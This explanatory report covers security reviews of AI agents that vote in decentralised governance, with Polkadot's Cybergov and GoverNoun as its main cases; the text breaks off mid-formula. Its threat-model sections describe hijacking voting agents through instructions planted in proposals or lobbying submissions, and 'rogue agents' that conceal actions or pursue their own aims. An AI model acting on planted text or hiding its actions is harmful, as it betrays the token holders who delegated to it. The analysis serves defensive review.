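# Security review of AI governance agents before they join a decentralised governance programme

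## AI agents that vote, and the programmes that admit them

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members set its rules and spend its money by voting on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Members usually hold the group's token, and a vote usually counts in proportion to the number of tokens behind it. The group keeps its money in a shared treasury, and when members vote to approve a payment, software on the blockchain makes it without a treasurer's signature.

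An *AI governance agent* is software, built around a language model, that analyses proposals and votes on them, or could do so. It generally uses voting power lent by other people. The main real case is Polkadot, a blockchain network on which the Web3 Foundation lent voting power to two such agents, Cybergov and GoverNoun, in 2025. Before an agent receives this power, a security review should check whether an outsider can hijack it, trick it or swap it for a different program without anyone noticing. It is hard to know what the review should look for without first understanding what a vote sets in motion.

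### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a team wants 80,000 DOT (Polkadot's token) from the treasury to build software. It normally posts the idea on a forum first, then submits a formal proposal, which Polkadot calls a referendum. The network sorts referenda into *tracks* according to how much they could change. According to Polkadot's *Origins and Tracks*, an upgrade of the network's core software goes on the Root track, with long periods and strict thresholds, while small funding requests move faster. The team's request belongs on the Medium Spender track, which covers sums up to about 100,000 DOT.

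A referendum's content is fixed when it is submitted. According to Polkadot Fellows' *Discussion phase for OpenGov referenda*, a draft proposal to add a separate feedback period, a team can no longer change its referendum in response to comments once the preparation period begins.

People can vote on a proposal immediately, but it can't pass yet. According to Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov*, a minimum time must first go by, the track must have a free slot, and someone must put down a refundable deposit. The minimum time is meant to stop an attacker with a lot of tokens from forcing a proposal through before anyone else has looked at it. In July 2024, Subsquare, a website for following Polkadot votes, listed a minimum time of four hours and a deposit of 200 DOT for the Medium Spender track. A 28-day decision period follows.

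The count is weighted by tokens, with a twist. Voters can multiply their weight by agreeing to lock their tokens: a 224-day lock counts six times, and no lock at all counts one tenth. The referendum then has to pass two tests at once:

- *Approval* is the weighted ayes divided by the weighted ayes and nays together.
- *Support* is the tokens voting aye or abstain, without the multiplier, divided by all the active tokens in the system.

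Polkadot Wiki gives the example of a network with 100 DOT. One account votes aye with 10 DOT at four times the weight, another votes nay with 5 DOT at double the weight, and a third abstains with 20 DOT. Approval is 40/50, or 80%, and support is 30%. The approval a referendum needs starts at 100% and falls towards 50% over the decision period. On this track, a referendum must stay above both the approval and support thresholds for four consecutive days, and the count restarts if it falls below either.

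The network then carries out the payment after a delay of at least a day. Polkadot's help page states plainly that referenda are not "suggestions" or "polls" for developers to implement at their discretion.

Other DAOs arrange the steps differently. ENS, which runs a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, first approved a programme of delegation rewards in a vote off the blockchain. A second, executable proposal, avsa.eth's *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, then moved 90,000 ENS tokens and 5 ETH out of the treasury. Many DAOs also use a *timelock*, a compulsory wait between approval and execution. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a timelock only postpones a bad action unless someone spots the problem in time and someone has the authority to cancel the action.

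### Few voters, and a few large delegates

In July 2024, Subsquare's page listed 65 open referenda, 27 of them on the Medium Spender track, and hardly anyone reads that many. The standard reason, given by Beccuti and Schneider (2026) in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, is that studying a proposal takes effort and one holder has little chance of changing the result. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that some holders are investors who spread their money across many projects so that they need not study each one. It also describes participation as very low in the vast majority of projects, where a small group of active voters, usually including some large holders, dominates the decisions.

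One response is to hold fewer votes. Polkassembly's *OpenGov Adjustments*, a Polkadot proposal that passed in 2025, called for cutting the number of referenda that four spending tracks can decide at once from 160 to 15, partly to reduce voter fatigue.

The other response is *delegation*: a holder lends voting power to another account and keeps the tokens. On Polkadot a holder can pick a different delegate for each track, say an engineer for software upgrades and an economist for spending. Delegation does get more tokens voted. It also piles them up. In the 52 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues had figures on individual delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated power and the top ten held about 98%. Many DAOs also set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a result to count. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could work it out, the largest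 delegate could meet the quorum alone. (Meeting a quorum is not the same as winning, since the proposal still needs its majority.)

It is also hard to get delegates to do the reading by paying them. Beccuti and Schneider model delegates who care only about their pay and their effort, and prove that when the evidence beforehand favours one side, no payment rule makes honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort.

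A machine delegate is appealing because it can read all 65 referenda. DeGov, a governance platform with its own AI delegate, tells members that they no longer need to monitor proposals once they have delegated to it. Such agents are still rare, though. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, using data from September 2026, and found 10 that described agents taking part in governance. Far more often, the word "governance" in a project's description meant only that its token carried voting rights. An AI delegate also addresses voter fatigue without addressing the concentration of voting power, since if it proves popular it becomes another very large delegate.

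Realms, a governance platform on the Solana blockchain, notes in its developer guide that any wallet can be a delegate, so AI agents need no change to the protocol. Neither the blockchain nor the voting software checks who or what controls a wallet. Screening happens, if at all, in a *governance programme*, a scheme that selects delegates and lends them voting power on stated terms. *Admission* is the programme's decision to give an applicant that power.

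### What an agent is made of

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, define an agent on a blockchain formally as a five-part object:

$$a = (id,\ keys,\ caps,\ M,\ \alpha)$$

Here $id$ is the agent's address on the blockchain, $keys$ are the cryptographic keys it controls, $caps$ are the capabilities its makers declare, $M$ is the underlying AI model, and $\alpha$ is its level of autonomy (assistive, semi-automatic or automatic). The definition leaves out most of the places where text enters the agent, which matter a great deal when the agent votes. It is more useful to follow a single vote through the process.

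First, the *data pipeline* detects a new proposal and gathers material about it. In the Realms guide, this material is the description, the transactions that the proposal would trigger and the DAO's settings. The experimental voter in *DAO-AI* (2025) also retrieves records of past deliberation. The pipeline then passes the material to the *model*, a language model that produces a verdict, along with standing *instructions* about how to judge. In *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, the software group Blockful describes its experiment in which each agent combines the proposal with the DAO's constitution and an openly stated bias, such as one in favour of public goods.

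Many agents also have a *memory*, a store of earlier votes or conversations that influences later ones, and *tools*, functions the model can call, such as a web search or a command to submit a vote. Submitting a vote requires a *signing key*, the secret that authorises transactions from the agent's account. Anyone with the key can vote, even if the model has not run. Realms advises operators to keep the key in a hardware module or an encrypted vault, although the sample code in the same guide reads it from a setting on the server.

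The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its servers and keys. The operator can usually replace any other part at short notice. Users can sometimes direct the agent too. In Event Horizon, a pool of voting power in the Arbitrum DAO, agents cast all the votes, but a participant can tell an agent how to vote. The public record shows only a signed vote, whether it came from the model, the operator, a user or a thief. Testing the model alone therefore covers one of the seven parts.

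### Four grades of authority

Polkadot matches the scrutiny of a proposal to the privilege it requests, and the same principle suits agents. An agent's privilege is whatever the system lets its key do, which may be more than the operator's description mentions. Xia and colleagues distinguish the capabilities an agent declares from its permissions, which are set by a separate function $P(a, t, s)$ that returns "allow" or "deny" when agent $a$ attempts transaction $t$ in state $s$. A reviewer should base the level of scrutiny on the permissions.

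An **advising** agent sorts proposals, summarises them or recommends a vote, and holds no important keys. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) surveys such uses, including systems that flag proposals whose code does not match their description. A bad summary does harm only by misleading people, so the review can concentrate on accuracy and slant. Errors or slant are already a serious matter if half the voters read the same summary.

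**Voting with delegated power.** An agent that holds delegated voting power can vote without anyone reading the model's output first. The review therefore covers the agent's key, its server, which version is running, and how well it resists manipulation. Other voters limit the damage, since one delegate normally can't pass a proposal alone, but this protection weakens as the agent's share of voting power grows.

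**Submitting proposals.** An agent at this grade chooses what everyone else votes on, including the code that will run. Realms suggests agents that propose scheduled payments, adjust settings when a measurement changes, or raise emergency proposals when a security threshold is crossed. Anyone who can manipulate these measurements can trigger a proposal, so the review has to cover the triggers. It also has to check that the generated code matches the proposal's description. An agent that can both propose and vote needs closer review, because an attacker who compromises it can submit a harmful proposal and cast the first votes for it.

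**Executing payments or code.** At this grade, an agent's mistake can cause a loss without a vote to catch it first. The dangerous case is an agent that decides what to execute. The "execution bot" that Realms describes only triggers transactions the DAO has already approved, which anyone may do and which requires very little trust. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, a last stage of development in which the combined verdict of several AI agents becomes the DAO's final decision, with no human oversight. Reviewers at this grade have to assume that the agent will eventually produce its worst possible output, and ask what limits outside the model would stop it.

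Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, similarly distinguished agents with unrestricted custody of a key from agents working under limited, revocable delegations in a March 2026 letter to the US standards agency NIST. The distinction is sound, although Consensys has an interest in it because it makes software for the limited kind.

### Why a vote is not an ordinary tool call

Businesses routinely connect language models to calendars and databases, usually without an admission procedure. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes what changes when the tool is a blockchain. An error in a call to a weather service does little harm because the call only fetches information. A blockchain transaction permanently changes the record, and anyone who holds the private key can authorise one.

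Governance makes this worse for reasons that have little to do with cryptography. The agent acts for people who delegated so that they wouldn't have to follow governance themselves, which makes it hard for them to notice when it goes wrong. It also works all day on texts whose authors want its vote and often want money too, whereas an office assistant may receive a hostile email only now and then. Some authors may try *prompt injection*, which means planting text in the material to make the agent follow their instructions, but ordinary persuasion may be enough. Consensys makes the general point that an agent with real authority "just needs to be wrong" to do damage, even if nobody has hacked it.

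A vote is often easier to reverse than the action it authorises. Polkadot voters can switch sides while a referendum is open, and Polkadot's *On-Chain Governance* describes special procedures for stopping a live referendum that turns out to be mistaken or malicious. Realms lets holders withdraw their delegation at any time. None of these measures recovers a payment that has already left the treasury.

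### What a security review consists of

People use the vocabulary loosely, so it is worth pinning down.

- A *code audit* is a systematic reading and analysis of source code and configuration for flaws.
- A *vulnerability assessment* finds and ranks weaknesses in the system as it actually runs, including its servers, accounts and credentials.
- *Red-teaming* is testing by simulated attack: people try to make the agent misbehave.
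- A *security review* is the whole examination before admission, with all of these inside it.

In blockchain circles, "audit" usually means an audit of smart contracts, the programs stored on the blockchain. Shen and colleagues describe the established tools, which scan code for known mistakes, explore its possible behaviour or prove its properties mathematically. They also note that the scanners raise many false alarms and handle complex business logic poorly. For an AI delegate, the contracts are often the smallest concern. The delegate uses the same DAO voting contract as everyone else and adds a server, a prompt and a key.

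There seems to be no standard admission review for AI voters. Ordinary security practice suggests this order:

1. **Application.** The operator identifies itself, states which grade of authority it wants and discloses its interests.
2. **Frozen version.** The operator fixes one version of the code, instructions, model and settings. Without this the findings may describe a program that no longer exists.
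3. **Threat model.** The reviewers write down what is at stake, who might attack, by what route and with what result. Doing this before the tests keeps them from testing only what is easy to test.
4. **Tests.** These include the code audit, the vulnerability assessment, the simulated attacks and trials of how the agent votes.
5. **Fixes.** The operator repairs what it can, and the reviewers test the repaired version, which becomes the new frozen one.
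6. **Decision.** The programme weighs the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the fixes and any limits, and admits the agent or turns it down.
7. **Conditions.** Admission comes with terms, such as a cap on voting power or a list of tracks that are off limits.
8. **Renewal.** Approval runs out after a set time. A new model or rewritten instructions should send the agent back to step 2 sooner than that.

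## What existing programmes asked of AI agents

As far as the public record shows, the Web3 Foundation used a much shorter process than that when it admitted Cybergov and GoverNoun in August 2025. They joined through Decentralized Voices, a programme in which the foundation lent outside delegates voting power from its own tokens for a few months at a time. The programme was designed for human delegates, and its published rules did not change when the two AI agents applied.

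### A tier meant for human experts

Decentralized Voices started in February 2024. Under the original terms, described in Distractive's *Decentralized Voices*, the programme lent voting power for three months to individual voters with a record of thoughtful participation, on the spending and tipping tracks only. Candidates had to publish a statement of their political philosophy.

By 2025 the programme had six DAO delegates, and many critics objected to so few holding so much power. In June the foundation proposed a redesign, *The Future of Decentralized Voices*, on the Polkadot forum. It would reduce each DAO delegate's power and add a tier of three to eight "doxxed individuals", people who had made their identities public. Each of these individuals would have about a tenth of a DAO delegate's voting power and would vote only on subjects they knew. The plan does not mention AI agents.

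A member of ChaosDAO who had been a delegate replied that no individual could keep up with the workload. The member suggested an automatic entry check instead, which would admit any address that had held tokens for a year or two, voted recently and had a verified identity for more than 30 days. These conditions all concern a wallet's history, so an AI agent with a qualifying wallet would pass whatever its code did.

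The fifth cohort ran from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. *DecentralizedVoices* (yay.oi, 2025) reported the selection on 25 August. Seven DAOs received 2 million DOT of voting power each, plus 30,000 KSM (the token of Kusama, Polkadot's sister network), and had to vote in at least half of all referenda. The AI agents Cybergov and GoverNoun and three individuals received 200,000 DOT and 5,000 KSM each, with no minimum number of votes. The two agents together held less than 3% of the cohort's 15 million DOT of voting power.

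These are amounts of voting power, which may be several times the number of tokens delegated. In the fourth cohort, the foundation had delegated one million DOT to each DAO at the sixfold multiplier for locked tokens. If it used the same multiplier for the agents, it delegated roughly 33,000 DOT to each, and only those tokens would count towards a referendum's support threshold.

### The published call

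*Countdown to August 5* (2025), the forum post that announced the deadline, told applicants to supply four things:

1. a Polkadot or Kusama address with on-chain identity fields;
2. a public forum post explaining how they decide their votes;
3. proof of past participation, such as votes, comments or forum threads;
4. the official application form.

The post also advised them to promise to abstain on referenda that would fund themselves or a competitor, and mentioned a new "one-delegate-one-human" rule. The published call mentions no code audit or attack test, and includes no question about who holds the signing key or whether the operator may change the software after approval. The foundation may have run checks that it did not publish.

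These requirements are reasonable for a person, whose past votes are a decent guide to their future ones. For an agent, though, most of this evidence is about the operator. An on-chain identity shows who is behind an account but not which program controls it. A past voting record helps only if the same program, with the same model and instructions, cast those votes. Neither agent's forum application lists earlier votes on Polkadot, though the operators may have given some on the form.

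### What the two applicants disclosed

Karim, who operates Cybergov, applied in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* under the agent's original name, MAGI-V0. Internoun, a contributor to the Ethereum group Nouns DAO, applied for GoverNoun in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*. The two posts differ a good deal in what a reviewer could learn from them.

| | Cybergov | GoverNoun |
|---|---|---|
| State at application | Under construction | Live for Nouns DAO on Ethereum; Polkadot version to follow |
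| Models | Three open-source language models, not named | DeepSeek and Llama |
| How it reaches a vote | Two of the three models must agree on aye or nay; otherwise it abstains | An analysis that takes in arguments from anyone; no decision rule given |
| Information used | Proposal, links, discussion threads and a curated set of facts about Polkadot | Nouns chat servers, the social network Farcaster, on-chain data and forums |
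| Participation | Abstention by default | A vote on every light-track proposal |
| Risks named | Invented facts, shallow understanding, imperfect reproducibility, manipulative proposals | None |
| Public record | Inputs and outputs of every vote | Reasoning for every vote, plus weekly reports |

Cybergov's three models read the same brief under different directives. One puts Polkadot's long-term growth first, another the health of the treasury and the developer community, and the third the network's security and decentralisation. In *Cybergov V0*, a technical write-up that Karim published after his selection, he justified using three models with an argument about juries. If each model reaches a sound judgement with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, a majority of the three does so with probability

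$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This is larger than $p$ whenever $p$ is between one half and 1. If each model is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, and if each is right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 78% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but Cybergov doesn't fit its assumptions very well. A misleading sentence in the shared brief reaches all three models, so their errors won't be independent in the cases that matter most for security. The formula also assumes that the models are looking for the same right answer, but Karim had deliberately told them to look for different things. Requiring two of them to agree may still be a sensible precaution, but the formula can't show how much it helps.

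Karim wrote that the models would "certainly" hallucinate (state things that are false) or misread context, and that he chose the light track because the system was experimental. He also foresaw that some proposals might contain text designed to manipulate the models, and said he had "still yet to decide what should happen in these cases." In a security review, this would be the first open finding, and a serious one, because strangers write the proposals, which are the agent's main input. The published record contains no follow-up from the foundation before it approved him. He deserves credit for raising the problem, which GoverNoun's application never mentions.

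GoverNoun needed an answer even more, because its central feature was a "lobby" system through which anyone could submit arguments and evidence for or against a proposal. Internoun promised that the agent would show which arguments had affected its analysis and would keep a permanent public record of the lobbying. This openness has some merit, since interested parties will try to sway a delegate anyway and it is better that they do it in public. But the system also gives every attacker a direct way to put text in front of the model, and the application doesn't explain how the agent weighs a submission or what it does with one that contains instructions instead of an argument. The public record would help people investigate a manipulated vote afterwards but wouldn't prevent one.

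Two other claims in the application needed questioning. Internoun declared "no conflicts of interest", and in the same post committed Nouns contributors to launching a collection of Nouns tokens on Polkadot. The launch may never have led to a funding request, but a reviewer would want to know what the agent would do if it did. The application also advertises the architecture as "unstoppable", which is a doubtful advantage in a delegate. The foundation could always take back its tokens, but the application doesn't say whether anyone could quickly stop a malfunctioning GoverNoun from voting in the meantime.

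### Was a small delegation safe enough?

Most respondents to Karim's application liked the idea. One supporter argued that the light track's delegation was modest enough to make the experiment "well worth taking the risk", and that success could justify a larger delegation or a separate track for language models. Another respondent was hesitant about AI in Polkadot governance generally, because of the choice of model and the data it would have or lack, but thought this design was cautious enough to try on the light track.

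That respondent still had reservations after the launch. By then Cybergov read only the text of a proposal, and the respondent pointed out that the budget, milestones and any earlier proposals are often in linked documents. Karim had a decent reason for excluding these documents. People can alter them after the vote, so nobody could later verify what the agent had read. He had the agent abstain when a proposal relied heavily on linked documents. Excluding them also keeps a lot of untrusted text away from the models, but it means the agent abstains on, or misjudges, proposals that a diligent human could assess.

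Another person asked whether Karim could override a vote if critical information came out later, and he eventually set up a public page for requesting a re-vote. None of the first nine replies addressed his open question about manipulative text.

The small-delegation argument holds for direct damage. A participant in the June debate complained that a single wallet was casting about 18 million DOT of voting power on large treasury proposals. Each agent had around 1% of that, so an attacker who took control of Cybergov would rarely have decided a referendum.

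A cap on the agent's delegation is less effective at limiting its influence on other voters. A group that had already served as delegates urged Karim to have the agent vote within about two days of a proposal's publication, so that the community and other delegates could see its decision early. If they use the agent as a first filter, a manipulated verdict can sway far more votes than the agent casts, whatever the cap. The foundation's 200,000 DOT also did not limit how much others could delegate, and Karim said he would consider the project successful if at least one other holder delegated to the agent. Supporters already hoped to scale the experiment up, so its small size could substitute for testing only temporarily.

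### Approval first, working system second

Karim's application described a system he was still building. According to *Cybergov V0*, building it took 10 to 15 hours over several days, and in the discussion beneath it he said he had built the system "over the past few days". Those days came after his selection, so the foundation seems to have approved a design and a person before the program was built.

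The program Karim launched differed from the design in his application in two ways that matter to a reviewer. According to the application, the evidence for each vote would be kept on IPFS, a distributed file network that identifies files by their cryptographic hashes. The launched version used ordinary cloud storage, and Karim published hashes separately so that others could detect changes. The original design also let the models look up more information when the brief was too thin, but the launched version abstained if a proposal depended on outside links. Both changes are defensible, and the second probably made the agent safer, but a code audit based on the application would have examined a different system from the one that ran.

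Even the agent's scope was unsettled. Karim had assumed that it would vote only on new referenda, but the foundation told him that all ongoing ones were included, so he had to adapt the system. When he mentioned this on the forum, he was planning to push updates that day. The system had a setting to delay each vote by a day or two, which would give proposers time to complete their text, but it was not yet in use. He also invited the public to suggest changes to the models' instructions. Such changes are normal for a hobby project in its first week, but they meant that there was no fixed version anyone could have reviewed.

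The published trials were limited. A proposal titled *AGI achieved on-chain* on Paseo, a Polkadot test network, announced a first trial of Cybergov's data collection, with voting to come next. Karim also submitted a proposal on Paseo to build a forest on the moon, and all three models voted nay. These trials showed that the parts worked together and that the models could reject a plainly absurd request, but they didn't show that the models could reject an attacker's proposal written to look sensible.

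Karim nevertheless took precautions that the published call had not asked for, including keeping the main account's key on an offline device. Although he was an applicant setting standards for himself, some delegates came to treat his choices as the standard. When Polkadot voters rejected the recusal rules in Clawbird Pty Ltd's *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol* (2025), the delegate group Le Nexus said it voted nay because Cybergov had already defined good standards for AI bots in governance.

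Cybergov had cast its first vote by the time Karim published his write-up. There is less evidence about GoverNoun. Its application thread contains no record of a vote and ends with a link to a first Polkadot version that its makers were still fine-tuning. The foundation never had to decide whether to renew either agent. In December 2025 it announced that the fifth cohort would be the last for now (Blockchain.News, *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5*, 2025).

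### The automated voter on the other list

Saxemberg, one of the seven DAOs in the cohort, was the third delegate whose votes came from software, and it held ten times as much voting power as Cybergov. Saxemberg says in its application, *Decentralized Voices*, that its votes are decided by a statistical model trained to predict how human members would have voted. Somebody runs the model by hand every Sunday. Saxemberg estimates that this approach cut the work from about seven full-time people to less than one, and says it was already fully in use throughout the third and fourth cohorts.

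This isn't an AI governance agent of the kind examined here, since Saxemberg doesn't describe a language model reading proposals and arguing its way to a verdict. A sentence planted in a proposal may well do less to such a system. But it can be wrong in its own way. The group deliberately biased the model towards nay while the price of DOT was low, for instance. Saxemberg also had a safeguard that neither declared AI agent offered, a guild of human members who could vote to turn any of the model's decisions into an abstention. (They could not turn a nay into an aye, or the reverse.)

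A programme that asks technical questions only of applicants who call themselves AI agents would therefore have missed the largest openly automated voter in this cohort. Such a programme would do better to ask all applicants what produces their votes.

### Blockful on Arbitrum

A year before Cybergov, Blockful had asked for much more. In its mid-2024 post *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, Blockful announced that it would seek 1 million ARB, the Arbitrum DAO's token, for each of five AI delegates. Blockful would write the guiding bias of two of them, one favouring public goods and the other favouring the DAO's longevity. Token holders would choose the other three in an online contest.

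The contest matters to a security review because it let strangers write the agents' standing instructions. Submissions closed at 8:00 on 7 July and voting ended at 16:30 the next day, which left a little over 32 hours to examine the entries. Blockful planned another contest once the DAO had voted on the delegation, so the first may have been mainly a demonstration. Still, anyone who won such a contest could influence the votes cast with 1 million ARB without access to the server or the key.

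The Arbitrum request was still a plan when the thread ended, with Blockful promising to post the formal proposal soon. Blockful's agents did vote in ENS DAO, running on the company's own servers. Blockful acknowledged in its project description that verifiable models would become necessary, but chose to put public experimentation first.

Arbitrum did end up with AI voters, but by a different route, through Event Horizon, which had received 7 million ARB to bring in human voters and later turned to AI agents. A delegate objected in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* that the DAO had never formally approved this change. A security review at admission would not have caught it, because there were no agents to review at that point.

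### NEAR's staged plan

NEAR, another blockchain network, has the most ambitious plan but has recorded the fewest AI votes. Its governance body, House of Stake, set out three phases. The first builds the voting system and a committee to screen proposals, and the second widens the body's responsibilities. Agents would not help to interpret proposals, vote on them or write them until the third. In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves describes a parallel progression from AI assistants to AI delegates and, eventually, an "AI CEO".

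Moving in stages is good for security if an agent has to pass a test before each new stage. The published outline gives the order of the phases but no criteria for reaching the next one. Early work didn't strictly follow that order either. A House of Stake working-group update listed possible functions for an assistant that one member was exploring, and these included autonomous voting as well as harmless tasks such as summarising proposals.

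House of Stake later announced joint research with Stanford OpenLab, a university group that studies decentralised systems, to begin in earnest in January 2026. It also said it was "actively developing verifiable AI delegates". One research question is whether blockchain verification can ensure that agents act transparently and within defined limits. This open question is the closest any of these programmes comes to a published security requirement. Verification can show that a particular program produced a vote, but a manipulative proposal may still sway that program.

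In 2026 House of Stake paused NEAR's formal role for endorsed delegates, which had been the most obvious way for an AI agent to join. The screening committee chose endorsed delegates by competition, and an AI delegate might one day have applied. House of Stake cited data up to 23 March suggesting that people lock up tokens to vote because of particular proposals, and much less because of who the delegates are.

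## Threat model and possible damage

None of these programmes appears to have published a threat model for its agents. Writing one isn't very hard. The reviewers list what is worth protecting, who might want it, and every way those people could get in. They then estimate what each attack would cost and what the attacker would gain, and test the cheap and damaging ones hardest.

Cybergov's most obvious assets are its votes, 200,000 DOT of voting power on each referendum, and the keys that control them. Karim keeps the main account's key offline, but according to *Cybergov V0* the program that submits votes loads the key of a *proxy account*, which can vote for the main account but can't spend its tokens. Anyone who took over the server running that program could vote without consulting any model. The treasury is also at risk, although the agent can affect it only through referendums in which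 other people vote too. The last asset is reputation, because other voters may follow the agent's verdicts, and an aye for an obvious fraud would embarrass the foundation that lent it the votes.

### Who might attack, and how

| Attacker | Likely aim | Routes in |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal author | Money from the treasury | Slanted or false claims, hidden instructions, linked pages that change later |
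| Operator | Favours for its own projects, or payment for votes | New instructions, a different model, doctored inputs, a vote signed by hand |
| Model or data supplier | Favours for a client, or no aim at all if someone has hacked the supplier | An altered model, false proposal text or prices |
| Rival delegate | The agent's delegations, or its embarrassment | Bait proposals, planted comments, repeated requests for a new vote |
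| Outside thief | Voting power to use or sell | A stolen key, a hijacked server, a poisoned software package |

Some of these routes are visible in Cybergov's published design. Before its three models see a proposal, one "neutral" language model answers some simple questions about the text and adds the answers to the brief. A proposal author who misleads that model has slanted the material for all three. The raw text comes from Subsquare's servers, which makes Subsquare a data supplier in the sense of the table. Anyone can ask for a re-vote, too, and language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a persistent author might get a better verdict by luck. (Karim noted that the public run numbers would expose anyone who kept re-running the models to get a particular result.)

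Karim wrote that, as the operator, he could forge the models' inputs, though not without leaving traces, and that he had no incentive to do so. A threat model can use his claim about traces, but it shouldn't rely on his lack of incentive, because an operator's incentives depend on who the operator is and what the agent is voting on that week.

### The OWASP list

Reviewers can start from an existing list of threats. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's ten categories and gives a real incident for most of them. Each category has a plausible counterpart in a voting agent.

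| OWASP category | Possible form in a voting agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A proposal contains instructions that change how the agent judges it |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent votes on the wrong referendum or with the wrong weight |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses the voting key, or the key can do more than vote |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with the model, a code library or the proposal feed |
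| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code while checking a proposal |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false "precedent" from one proposal affects later votes |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a message between the models and the program that signs votes |
| 8. Cascading failures | Other agents copy a wrong verdict |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades human voters to back a bad proposal |
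| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it is doing or pursues aims of its own |

The incidents come mostly from office assistants and coding tools. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate goal hijacking with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. The security company Aikido highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy that its task requires. This principle transfers well to governance, where an agent that judges small spending requests doesn't need a key that can vote on software upgrades.

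The list fits less well where voting differs from office work. It mostly treats the agent as something its owner wants to protect, but in a governance programme the owner is also a possible attacker. An operator who rewrites the instructions to favour a friend's project hasn't technically hijacked the agent, since the operator is entitled to change them. Persuasion also fits awkwardly, because an agent that believes a team's exaggerated record is still pursuing its proper goal, with bad information. Nor do the ten categories cover conflicts of interest, bought votes, or how the tally determines whether a wrong vote changes the outcome.

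Two agents with different operators can fail together without exchanging a message if both run the same model and read the same proposal. The term "cascading failures" does not quite cover this problem.

### What captured votes have done

Reviewers have to judge the possible consequences from attacks on DAOs such as the following, none of which involved an AI voter as far as the accounts show.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, lost about $182 million to an attack in April 2022, and the attacker kept less than half of it. The attacker borrowed around $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and turned it into more than two thirds of the votes. The attacker then used an emergency procedure to pass and execute a proposal immediately. Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026) describes the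 usual remedy, a snapshot that counts tokens at an earlier block, so that an attacker has to buy them or borrow them for longer than one transaction. A reviewer should check that the DAO uses one. But a snapshot makes delegates more attractive targets, because they already hold voting power when it is taken.

In May 2023 an attacker took control of the DAO that governs Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. According to the security firm Neodyme, the attacker copied an old proposal's code, added a function that allowed the code to be replaced later, and described the logic as identical. After voters approved the proposal, he awarded himself enough votes to control the DAO and took tokens worth roughly $1–2 million. An agent that reads only descriptions would have had to rely on the attacker's claim. Neodyme also describes an attack that October on Synthetify, an inactive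 DAO. The attacker first submitted spam proposals to see whether anyone was watching, then disguised a harmful proposal as more spam. Reviewers can test an agent against this tactic by giving it nineteen junk proposals and checking how carefully it reads the twentieth.

In July 2024, a group of large token holders at Compound, a lending service, submitted proposal 289, which would move 499,000 COMP tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment vault that the group had set up. Many people called it an attack, though the group presented it as an ordinary investment and hid very little. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000, and the group dropped the plan after negotiations. An agent would have needed to notice who would control the money and ask whether that was acceptable, because the proposal contained no malicious text for a filter to catch. A delegate with just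 under 2% of the votes cast could have reversed the result by switching sides.

Close results matter more when a few voters decide the outcome. Messias's *Understanding Blockchain Governance* found that, on average, 2.84 voters were enough to supply half the votes on a proposal.

The attacks of 2026 were mostly cruder. The attacker in Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) spent about $951 on governance tokens and exploited no flaw in the contracts. Most of the loss was in ether, about $6.9 million, and the rest was largely in a dollar-backed token, according to Faridi (2026) in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback*. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reports that an attacker used $20,200 of tokens to take control of applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that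 had been in maintenance mode since June. The attacker took $1.8 million before operators paused Neutron and the much larger Cosmos Hub, which was paused for about 24 hours. In July, Antipov (2026) reported a similar purchase at BonkDAO in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов* ("They bought up the votes and stole $20 million").

In DAOs as cheap to buy as these, an attacker would have little reason to hijack an AI delegate. The agent matters there as a defender, and it has to be monitoring the vote at the right time. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* describes a last-minute ballot in October 2026, before about $1 million in collateral moved. An agent that votes early and doesn't check again could miss a late change like this, and so could one whose server an attacker has knocked offline for the final hour.

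Defenders did better when they had time to act. In March, an attacker with about $1,800 of tokens put $1 million at risk at Moonwell, a lending service. DL News found 68% of votes against the attacker's proposal the day before voting ended, though undisclosed wallets could still have changed that. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* adds that a designated emergency group could override the vote. In *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, Faridi (2026) reports that Binance's monitoring caught a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury in August, with less than 48 hours to spare.

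Polkassembly's *Referendum #1322* describes how an account captured the governance of Parallel Finance, a separate blockchain attached to Polkadot. The account installed software that gave it administrator privileges and transferred funds out.

### When an attack pays

A simple inequality connects these cases. An attack pays when

$$V \times \Delta p > C,$$

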